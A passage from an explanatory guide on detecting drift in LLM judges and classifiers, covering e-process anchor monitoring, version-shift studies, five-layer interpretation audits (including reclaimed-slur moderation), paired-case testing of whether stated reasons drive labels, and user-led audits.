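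4. Compare g with its average for the original judge, q. The judge may always have been somewhat generous, so what counts is a departure from that average.
5. Add up the evidence of a departure with a running bet, and raise an alarm when the winnings are large enough.

A drop in the product's quality cannot affect the anchors, because the product doesn't regenerate them. Only a change in the judge, or chance, can set off the alarm on the anchors.

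### Winnings as evidence

The running bet, called an e-process, is like that of a gambler who starts with one dollar and can never go into debt. Before each anchor, she stakes some of her money on the judge having become stricter. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so on average she neither wins nor loses, however long she plays. The chance that her dollar ever grows to 100 dollars is then at most 1 in 100. If it does, a change in the judge is the more plausible explanation.

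Her money W after anchor n is:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × [1 + λₙ(q − gₙ)]

A gambler must choose the size of the bet, λ, before the next score arrives, using only past results, and keep it low enough that W can't become negative. A gambler who bets that the judge has become more lenient uses (gₙ − q) instead.

Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the judge hasn't changed and g happens to be 0.6 and then 0.4, the money is multiplied by 0.9 and then by 1.1, so one dollar becomes 99 cents. If the judge becomes stricter by 0.15 and every g is 0.425, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.075. The dollar grows past 100 dollars after 64 anchors, or 320 live items if there is one anchor for every five. In one of Li's tests, where the largest shift was about this size, the median delay was 370 items.

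Li placed two bets, one in each direction, on each of five scoring criteria. The monitor raised an alarm if any of the ten bets reached 100 dollars. Each bet had at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10 × 1% = 10%, no matter how long the monitor ran or how often anyone checked it.

### False alarms from repeated testing

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single test at a planned time, so repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. A help desk that tests for a fall in agreement every month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent.

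Li compared three monitors on the same anchor scores. One ran a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchors after each new anchor, which Li describes as standard industry practice. Another used Page–Hinkley, a classical change-detection method, which Li first tuned on separate data without drift. The table gives results for ratings of chatbot answers, with results for summaries of Reddit posts in parentheses.

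| Monitor | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected a slightly more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% (67%) | 73% (83%) |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% (3%) | 8% (40%) |
| E-process | 3% (3%) | 97% (83%) |

The z-test's detection rate is not comparable with the others because the test often raised an alarm before the judge had changed, in 16 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 10 of 60 on the summaries.

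### None, system or judge

A second set of e-processes watches the live scores for a drop. A cheap model scores every item, and the main judge scores a sample of them to correct the cheap model's errors. Two alarms are therefore possible, and Li's rule turns them into a verdict:

- None, if neither alarm goes off.
- Judge, if the anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm or within a set number of items after it.
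- System, if the live alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that number.

The waiting period, which Li calls the guard window, exists because a judge that becomes stricter also lowers the live scores. If the live alarm goes off first, an operator who acted on it immediately would blame a healthy product for the judge's change. At 1,000 items a month, a 300-item window lasts about nine days.

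Li replayed streams of 1,200 items and introduced each change at item 300. The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The prompt change kept the same model but used stricter instructions, such as to choose the lower score when in doubt.

| What changed | Correct verdict | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
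| The product | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| The judge's version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge's prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The judge's prompt and the product | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The version change was an easy test of attribution because the live monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. A false "system" verdict was therefore unlikely. Li's monitor got ten of the runs on summaries wrong, each time by missing the change rather than misattributing it.

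The stricter prompt is more informative because it could mislead the live monitor. On the chatbot answers, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items, but in only 91 with a window of 50. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there because scores from a changed judge can't be trusted. An operator who fixed the judge and checked nothing else would miss the product's decline.

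A monitor also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, Li's monitor detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. In a test with a larger, simulated shift, it wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. The live alarm went off about 300 items before the anchors could reveal the change in the judge.

The live alarm worked much better when it monitored each topic separately. Li simulated a mild drop in the helpfulness of answers to creative requests, which the cheap model didn't detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the main judge scored 30% of items. With the same number of scores, a monitor that kept a separate e-process for each topic and criterion detected it in about 72% of runs. The anchors still pool all topics, which Li notes makes them slower to detect a judge that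 has changed on only one topic, as a help desk's system might on payroll tickets.

These results all come from one single-author preprint. The judges' scores and the human ratings are real, but the streams are simulated, and the drops in product quality come from items that Li selected. The 60 successful runs are reshuffled replays of one version change, so they are weak evidence of how the method would handle other updates.

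### Changes that an average conceals

Li's bets follow the average difference between the judge and the human labels, so opposite errors can cancel, as they did in the help desk's flag rate. An operator can avoid this by betting on disagreement instead, setting g to 1 when the system's label differs from the frozen one and 0 when it matches. The formula still works, although Li didn't test this version.

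Real model updates change how cases rank against each other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the average score shifts, measured in standard deviations. Its last column shows how much more the set of proposals ranked in the top 30% changed between versions than when the same version scored them twice.

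| Version change | Shift on the anchors | Shift on other proposals | Extra change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 14 points |

The new Gemma was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its small average shift hid a large change. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different rationale for each. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating scores that have merely shifted, rescoring the cases if their order has changed, and not deploying the new version if the scores have collapsed onto one value. They propose checking for these problems with about 200 scoring calls before a switch. Gemma's shift was almost three times as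 large on the anchors, half of which were specially constructed, as on the other proposals, so there is reason to draw anchors from ordinary traffic.

Detecting an average shift takes fewer cases. Sunkavalli had successive versions of commercial and open models grade the same Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes moved the average grade, by between 19 and 133 points. At the largest change, a school would have seen its average grade fall by 133 points even though the students' work hadn't changed. Rescoring 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. Human grades on 100 essays were enough to correct the average almost exactly, but not the errors on individual essays.

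An operator should also rerun the anchors after every edit to the prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that minor choices, such as the prompt's phrasing or the model, can shift the results of labeling business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points.

### Fresh labels on the same anchors

Like any frozen test set, the anchors cannot show a change in what people mean, and an update that follows the customers' new meaning would trigger the alarm with the verdict "judge". Li acknowledges that frozen labels can become outdated and suggests relabeling the anchors periodically, but leaves the best way to do this to future work.

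A monitor could fill the gap with another bet, on whether current users still agree with the frozen labels. This is an inference from Li's method, and none of the studies above tests it. The baseline would be the 6% rate at which the original raters disagreed with themselves when they labeled tickets twice. Suppose payroll clerks label random anchors one at a time and differ from the frozen labels on 18% of them. With λ = 2, each difference multiplies the money by 1 + 2 × 0.94 = 2.88, and each match multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.88. The money would typically pass 20 dollars after about 35 labels. Using 20 dollars as the alarm threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

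Together, the two bets would separate changes in the system from changes in meaning:

| System against frozen labels | Users against frozen labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | If the live gap has grown, the cases have changed |
| Alarm | No alarm | The system has changed |
| No alarm | Alarm | The meaning has changed |
| Alarm | Alarm | Both have changed, so compare the system with the fresh labels |

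The bet on users' labels needs the same care as any re-annotation. It could raise a false alarm if the clerks' standard shifts while they label, or if the 6% baseline is too low because the company estimated it from few tickets. Li handles a similar problem in the live monitor by ignoring drops of up to 0.05.

After an alarm, the company should keep the old labels and store the fresh ones next to them, with dates. If each round of labels replaced the last as the baseline, a meaning that shifted by one point a quarter might never trigger an alarm, even after moving four points in a year. When new kinds of tickets appear, the company also needs to add them to the anchors. Only 2% of the old tickets were about small faults near payday, so a set of 200 anchors would contain about four of them, too few to show how clerks judge the tickets that cause nearly half of their disagreements with the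 system.

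## What does an audit of a system's interpretations examine?

An anchor set can show the help desk that its system has changed, but not what the system now counts as urgent or why. To find that out, the company needs an interpretation audit, in which an auditor examines how a system applies one category term to chosen cases, looking at more than the labels it assigns. The auditor picks cases near the term's boundary, where different readings of the term produce different labels, rather than the random sample needed for a score that estimates how often the system is wrong.

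Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, divide such an audit into five layers. The help-desk examples in the table are invented.

| Layer | What the auditor checks | Example at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the written rules say about the case | Whether the ticket policy mentions paydays |
| Decision | Which label the system gives, and whether it gives the same one again | Whether a tax-table fault before payday counts as urgent |
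| Reasoning | How the system explains the label | Whether the explanation refers to the deadline |
| Disparity | For whom the system errs | Whether payroll tickets get more wrong labels |
| Steering | Whether different wording changes the label | Whether a sentence about deadlines in the prompt helps |

Problems in different layers need different repairs. If the policy never mentions paydays, the company has to decide whether they matter before it can count ignoring them as an error. If the policy does mention them and the system still ignores them, the prompt or the model needs fixing.

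### Testing the layers on reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang applied the five layers to slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Members may use such a word with pride or affection, but in other contexts the same word is an attack. If a moderation system can't distinguish these uses, it silences people it is supposed to protect.

The 300 English posts came from an existing collection called IYKYK, with 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. Chance and Chang used the majority label, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of posts and "derogatory" for the rest.

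One audit tested four general-purpose models, each paired with a related moderation system: GPT-4o with OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama 3.1 with Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Gemma 2 with Google's ShieldGemma, and WildLlama with AllenAI's WildGuard. Perspective API, which Jigsaw is about to close, served as a baseline.

The written policies differ in how clearly they settle whether proud use of a reclaimed word counts as hate. LlamaGuard's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race, so this use doesn't qualify. ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs as violations but permits positive references to a protected group, so it supports either answer. WildGuard's documentation lists hate speech without defining it, and its output doesn't show which category a post violated.

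None of the systems reliably matched the communities' labels, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been correct for about 59% of them. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a longer prompt that defined the terms. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and labeled about 37% of all posts correctly. LlamaGuard put most of the posts it flagged in its hate category, whether reclaimed or derogatory, although its policy gives grounds to separate them. As a group, the systems built for moderation did no better than the general-purpose models.

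Most systems agreed best with the community on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where the highest kappa was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. With only 100 posts per slur, the margin of error for kappa is roughly 0.2, so the small negative values could be due to chance. But even chance-level agreement means that the systems had little or no ability to recognize how Black communities use the word.

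Five of the systems also explained their labels, and their explanations were very similar even though their labels often differed. When they called a use of the f-word reclaimed, they mentioned LGBTQ identity without prompting. For the n-word, they referred only to "communities" in general until the prompt mentioned group membership.

### What a definition changed

For the steering layer, Chance and Chang gave the models a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". ShieldGemma's prompt contains its hate speech policy, so they added a sentence saying reclaimed language is not a violation. They treated LlamaGuard and WildGuard as impossible to steer.

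With the definitions, F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama and WildLlama. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a system has learned the distinction, as ShieldGemma's results show. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the added sentence lowered its estimated probability of a violation for both kinds of post:

| Posts | Average change, reclaimed | Average change, derogatory |
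|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The sentence lowered ShieldGemma's estimates for other posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it worked much like a higher cutoff. If ShieldGemma had applied it as written, only the estimates for reclaimed posts would have fallen. F1 rose because most of the posts were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, but ShieldGemma may now miss more real attacks. An auditor who tests new wording should therefore include cases that the wording is not supposed to affect.

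The definitions had a more visible effect on the explanations. Words such as "pride", "camaraderie" and "low opinion" became common, and the models used the supplied vocabulary to justify either label. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. With the short prompt, the models had more often cited features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify their decisions more than how they make them.

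That conclusion is plausible, but their data can't fully establish it. They measured the effect on decisions by counting changed labels and the effect on explanations by comparing word frequencies, and these measures have no common scale. In addition, only the longer prompt told the models to assume, as the community members had, that each author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the models the same question the people had answered.

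The comparison between systems is also rough. LlamaGuard returns "safe" or "unsafe", and WildGuard judges whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, so Chance and Chang had to count "unsafe" and "harmful" as "derogatory". If LlamaGuard flagged an affectionate post for its sexual content, the study would count that as misreading a slur. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, so the results don't show how well current models handle reclaimed words. The study is more useful as a model for other audits than as a ranking of systems.

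### Broad and narrow readings of a rule

An auditor can also measure the direction in which a system's reading leans. He and colleagues, whose five models often disagreed about rules adapted from Anthropic's principles, did this without human labels. For each rule, their procedure amounts to four steps:

1. Ask the model whether the response in a conversation complies with the rule, without any guidance on how to interpret it.
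2. Ask again with an instruction to read the rule broadly, by its purpose, and once more with an instruction to read it narrowly, by its text.
3. Keep only the conversations on which the broad and narrow instructions lead to opposite verdicts.
4. Check which of these two verdicts the model gave when it had no guidance.

If the unguided verdict matches the broad one B times and the narrow one N times, then:

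leaning = (B − N) / (B + N)

The score is +1 for a model that always reads the rule broadly and −1 for one that always reads it narrowly. The models generally preferred broad readings, but the strength of that preference varied greatly by rule. Broad readings dominated completely for a rule about minimizing existential risks for humanity, but most of the models favored narrow readings of a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions.

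For some rules, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of the conversations. Counting dissent this way treats a lone dissenter like an even split, so He and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the verdicts:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of models that gave each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. An auditor can start with the rules that have high entropy. Such disagreement extends beyond these models and rules. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time.

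Rewriting a rule can make verdicts more consistent, but sometimes it does so by changing what the rule requires. He and colleagues had a language model revise five rules until a judge model reached nearly the same verdicts under 12 styles of interpretation. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision required only that responses "not promote or condone" them, and the rule's average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A response containing only a pasta recipe satisfies the revised rule but arguably not the original. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, which may be fair for the conversations the rule's author had in mind. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

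### Repeating the probe at each release

A single measurement of leaning describes the system's current reading. The operator can test for drift by repeating the measurement for every new version. Suppose the help desk keeps 60 tickets that are urgent on a broad reading (anything that stops someone's work) but not on a narrow one (outages only). The old version calls 42 of them urgent and 18 ordinary, so its leaning is (42 − 18) / 60 = 0.4. The new version calls 24 urgent and 36 ordinary, so its leaning is (24 − 36) / 60 = −0.2. If 20 tickets changed from urgent to ordinary and two changed the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 tries.

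The tickets must stay the same from one release to the next. He et al. chose conversations by each model's own verdicts, so two versions would be tested on different sets and their leanings would not be strictly comparable. The help desk can avoid this by having people decide once which tickets get different verdicts under the two readings.

The wording of the question must stay the same too. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) had 15 language models answer questions of interpretation about 138 scenarios, with nine versions of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the judgment was not the same across all nine versions. This is a strict standard, because one differing judgment out of nine counts as inconsistency. Still, an operator who rephrases the probe between releases could mistake the effect of the phrasing for drift. It is safer to fix several phrasings,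 average the results, and run the old version of the system twice to see how often its labels change by chance.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar routine for a language model that labels content under a written policy. The operator compares the model's labels with those of policy experts and doesn't launch a metric until they are close enough. It then repeats the comparison with updated expert labels to catch changes in the policy, the content or the model. Like Netflix's weekly comparison, this checks whether the model follows the policy but not whether the policy matches what users mean.

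### When the policy is a prompt

Many operators now write their policy directly into a language model's prompt, so they can change a rule in minutes by editing a sentence, without retraining anything. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this convenience is deceptive.

One technical reason they give is that the model developer's instructions outrank the operator's. An instruction that the operator writes as a firm rule may conflict with others the model has been given. Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend testing how much a prompt changes the model's judgments, which the steering layer does.

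They also point out that volunteer moderators discuss hard cases when applying a community's rules, and that these discussions change the rules as the community changes. If a model takes over, the volunteers lose practice at making these decisions, and the community may rewrite its rules so that the model can apply them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement deliberation, and that users should be able to contest the results.

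The paper is a short argument without an experiment, so it doesn't show how often these harms occur. Human deliberation is no guarantee of consistency either, given how often Reddit moderators overrule each other. Prompts also have an advantage that the argument underrates. Anyone with access to a prompt can read the policy in it and edit it, and Chance and Chang could correct only systems that worked this way. (They may have given up on LlamaGuard too early, because Neumann and colleagues describe it as taking its safety categories as an input, which an operator could presumably edit.)

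Still, drift can be harder to detect when people stop applying the term themselves, because a monitor compares the system's decisions with theirs. If nobody has decided such cases for a year, there may be no settled human reading to use. The help desk could maintain one by having payroll clerks and support staff label 20 tickets each month, first separately and then in discussion. The separate labels show how much people disagree, and the discussion produces reasons that the company can add to the policy.

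### A paired-ticket audit of "urgent"

A small audit can cover all five layers. Suppose the help desk takes 80 real tickets near the boundary and writes two versions of each that differ in one feature. For example, both versions report a wrong overtime rate in a tax table, but payday is three weeks away in one and two days away in the other. The audit tests four features, with 20 pairs for each.

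Four payroll clerks and four technology users each label 40 tickets, so every ticket gets one label from each group, for a total of 320 labels. Nobody sees both versions of a pair, because people who notice the difference may feel they ought to react to it. The system labels all 160 tickets and gives a reason for each label. The next table shows how many of the 20 tickets in each set are labeled urgent without and with the feature.

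| Feature | Written policy | Technology users | Payroll clerks | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday is in two days | Silent | 1 → 2 | 2 → 16 | 1 → 2 |
| A service is down | Makes a ticket more urgent | 2 → 17 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 19 |
| The whole office is affected | Makes a ticket more urgent | 2 → 9 | 1 → 8 | 2 → 8 |
| The ticket is in capital letters | Silent | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 6 |

The payday row shows a criterion that affects the clerks' judgments but not the system's output. The policy doesn't mention dates, so the output is consistent with it, and the company must decide whether to change the policy. In the service row, the system's output matches both the policy and the technology firms' judgments, while the clerks hardly react. One policy may not suit everyone, so the company may need a separate one for payroll customers. The office row needs no repair because all three columns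 rise by about the same amount.

Neither group cares about capital letters, so the system's reaction to them is a mistake whichever population it is meant to serve, like the false alarms over the word "you". If five pairs changed to urgent and none changed the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The company can settle whether the changes are due to chance by running the system on 200 more pairs, which needs no more human labels as long as people remain indifferent to capitals.

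To test a repair, the company adds a sentence to the policy saying that a fault likely to delay a payday is urgent, then runs the system again. If the payday row changes from 1 → 2 to 1 → 15, the sentence has worked as intended. If it changes to 12 → 16, the sentence has made the system mark nearly any ticket that mentions payday as urgent, a general shift like the one ShieldGemma showed.

The same 160 tickets can then serve as an anchor set, which the system relabels at each release and people relabel occasionally. Engineers who know the tickets may adjust the prompt until the system labels those particular tickets correctly, so the company should keep a second set that the engineers never see.

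The edits need care because they can imply other differences. A ticket about a service that is down suggests that more people are affected, so both versions should state how many. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they", they had to assume that the change did not affect each comment's toxicity. In this audit, people label both versions, so the company can check how the edit affects people's interpretation. The audit cannot measure the size of the interpretation gap, because its tickets are neither randomly chosen nor entirely real.

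### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A system's explanation is further model output, and it may not describe how the model reached its label. Chance and Chang's results give reason to doubt such explanations. Explanations are weak evidence of what decided the label if several systems give similar explanations but different labels, or if words from one definition appear in the justifications of both labels. Neither result proves that the explanations were false, because short explanations in a fixed format would resemble each other anyway, and a model that really applied a definition would probably repeat its words.

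Asking a model for its reason several times doesn't show whether the reason is true, because a model can repeat a false reason as reliably as a true one. In Chance and Chang's study, repeated explanations from the same model were almost identical, and for three of the models they were completely identical.

Comparing paired tickets is a better test because it shows whether the label changes when the supposed reason is removed. Suppose the system's explanations mention the deadline for 12 of the 20 tickets with payday in two days. If the deadline had driven its decisions, moving payday to three weeks away should have changed many labels, but only one more ticket was urgent with the near date than with the far one. The explanations for the capital-letter tickets might never mention capitals, although adding them turned five tickets urgent. An auditor should use stated reasons to choose which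 feature to vary next, and base the finding on the changed labels.

This test can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. For example, payday may make no difference when a fault is small but change the result when several people are affected. Detecting that would require sets of four versions instead of two. The test also depends on the auditor thinking of the right feature.

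### Who chooses the cases?

An auditor who had never worked in a payroll office might have tested outages, headcounts and capital letters, and reported that the system interprets "urgent" much as intended. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that experts are not always aware of new ways in which a system harms a community. Lam, Pan and colleagues give the example of Twitter in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Twitter had apparently tested its automatic image cropping for racial and gender bias and found none, but in 2020 users discovered that it tended to focus on white faces and on women.

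One response is to let users lead the audit. The difficulty is that one person can't label the thousands of cases needed to find a pattern. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel that extends a few labels to many cases. It audits Perspective API's toxicity scores in four steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the boundary between toxic and nontoxic.
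2. A model predicts how this user would rate thousands of other comments. It learns from the audited system's own training data, in a form that keeps each rater's labels separate.
3. The tool compares the predictions with Perspective's scores and shows the topics on which they differ most.
4. The user explores those topics, picks out examples and writes a report for the developer.

The prediction uses collaborative filtering, the kind of film-recommendation technique that Gordon and colleagues used for *Jury Learning*. In a simplified version, the model averages the ratings that past raters gave a comment, giving more weight to raters who are more similar to the user. If three raters have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and rated the comment 4, 3 and 1, the prediction is (0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) / 1.8 ≈ 3.2. This requires a dataset that records individual ratings from many raters, such as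 the survey by Kumar and colleagues, rather than only the majority vote.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already reported and some that had received little attention. For example, they found that Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged too many reclaimed slurs, the subject that Chance and Chang later audited in detail. They sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. A developer who knows about this disagreement can't satisfy both groups but can choose deliberately between them.

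This approach can understate drift because it predicts new users' labels from past raters' labels. If all the help desk's past raters worked at technology firms, the model would match a payroll clerk with the technology staff whose labels happened to resemble hers on 20 tickets. Its predictions for her would probably be too close to their labels, making the gap look smaller than it is. The company therefore needs real labels from a number of clerks before it can extend any one clerk's labels to other tickets, and it should have people confirm the predicted disagreements before it counts them.

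A more recent tool collects users' accounts of real conversations instead of relying on predictions. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 college students used ChatGPT for two weeks and reported on interactions they thought worth reflecting on. Each report linked the conversation to the student's purpose, an assessment of how it went and a rating. The students submitted 206 reports and gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, but they did not achieve their goal in 23.1% of the conversations analyzed. Because the students chose what to report, 23.1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails, but it shows that the average rating can be high even when many conversations fail. The students' stated purposes help explain these failures. One category of failure was misinterpretation, where the model answered a different question from the one the student had asked.

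A help desk could add a similar question to its tickets, asking what the sender needed and by when. Payroll clerks would soon mention paydays, and the auditor could build pairs around them. Users seldom report errors in their favor, so the company should also look for features to test among the errors in a random labeled sample. It should set the rule for choosing tickets before anyone sees how the system labels them, so that an auditor can't pick cases that make the system look good or bad.
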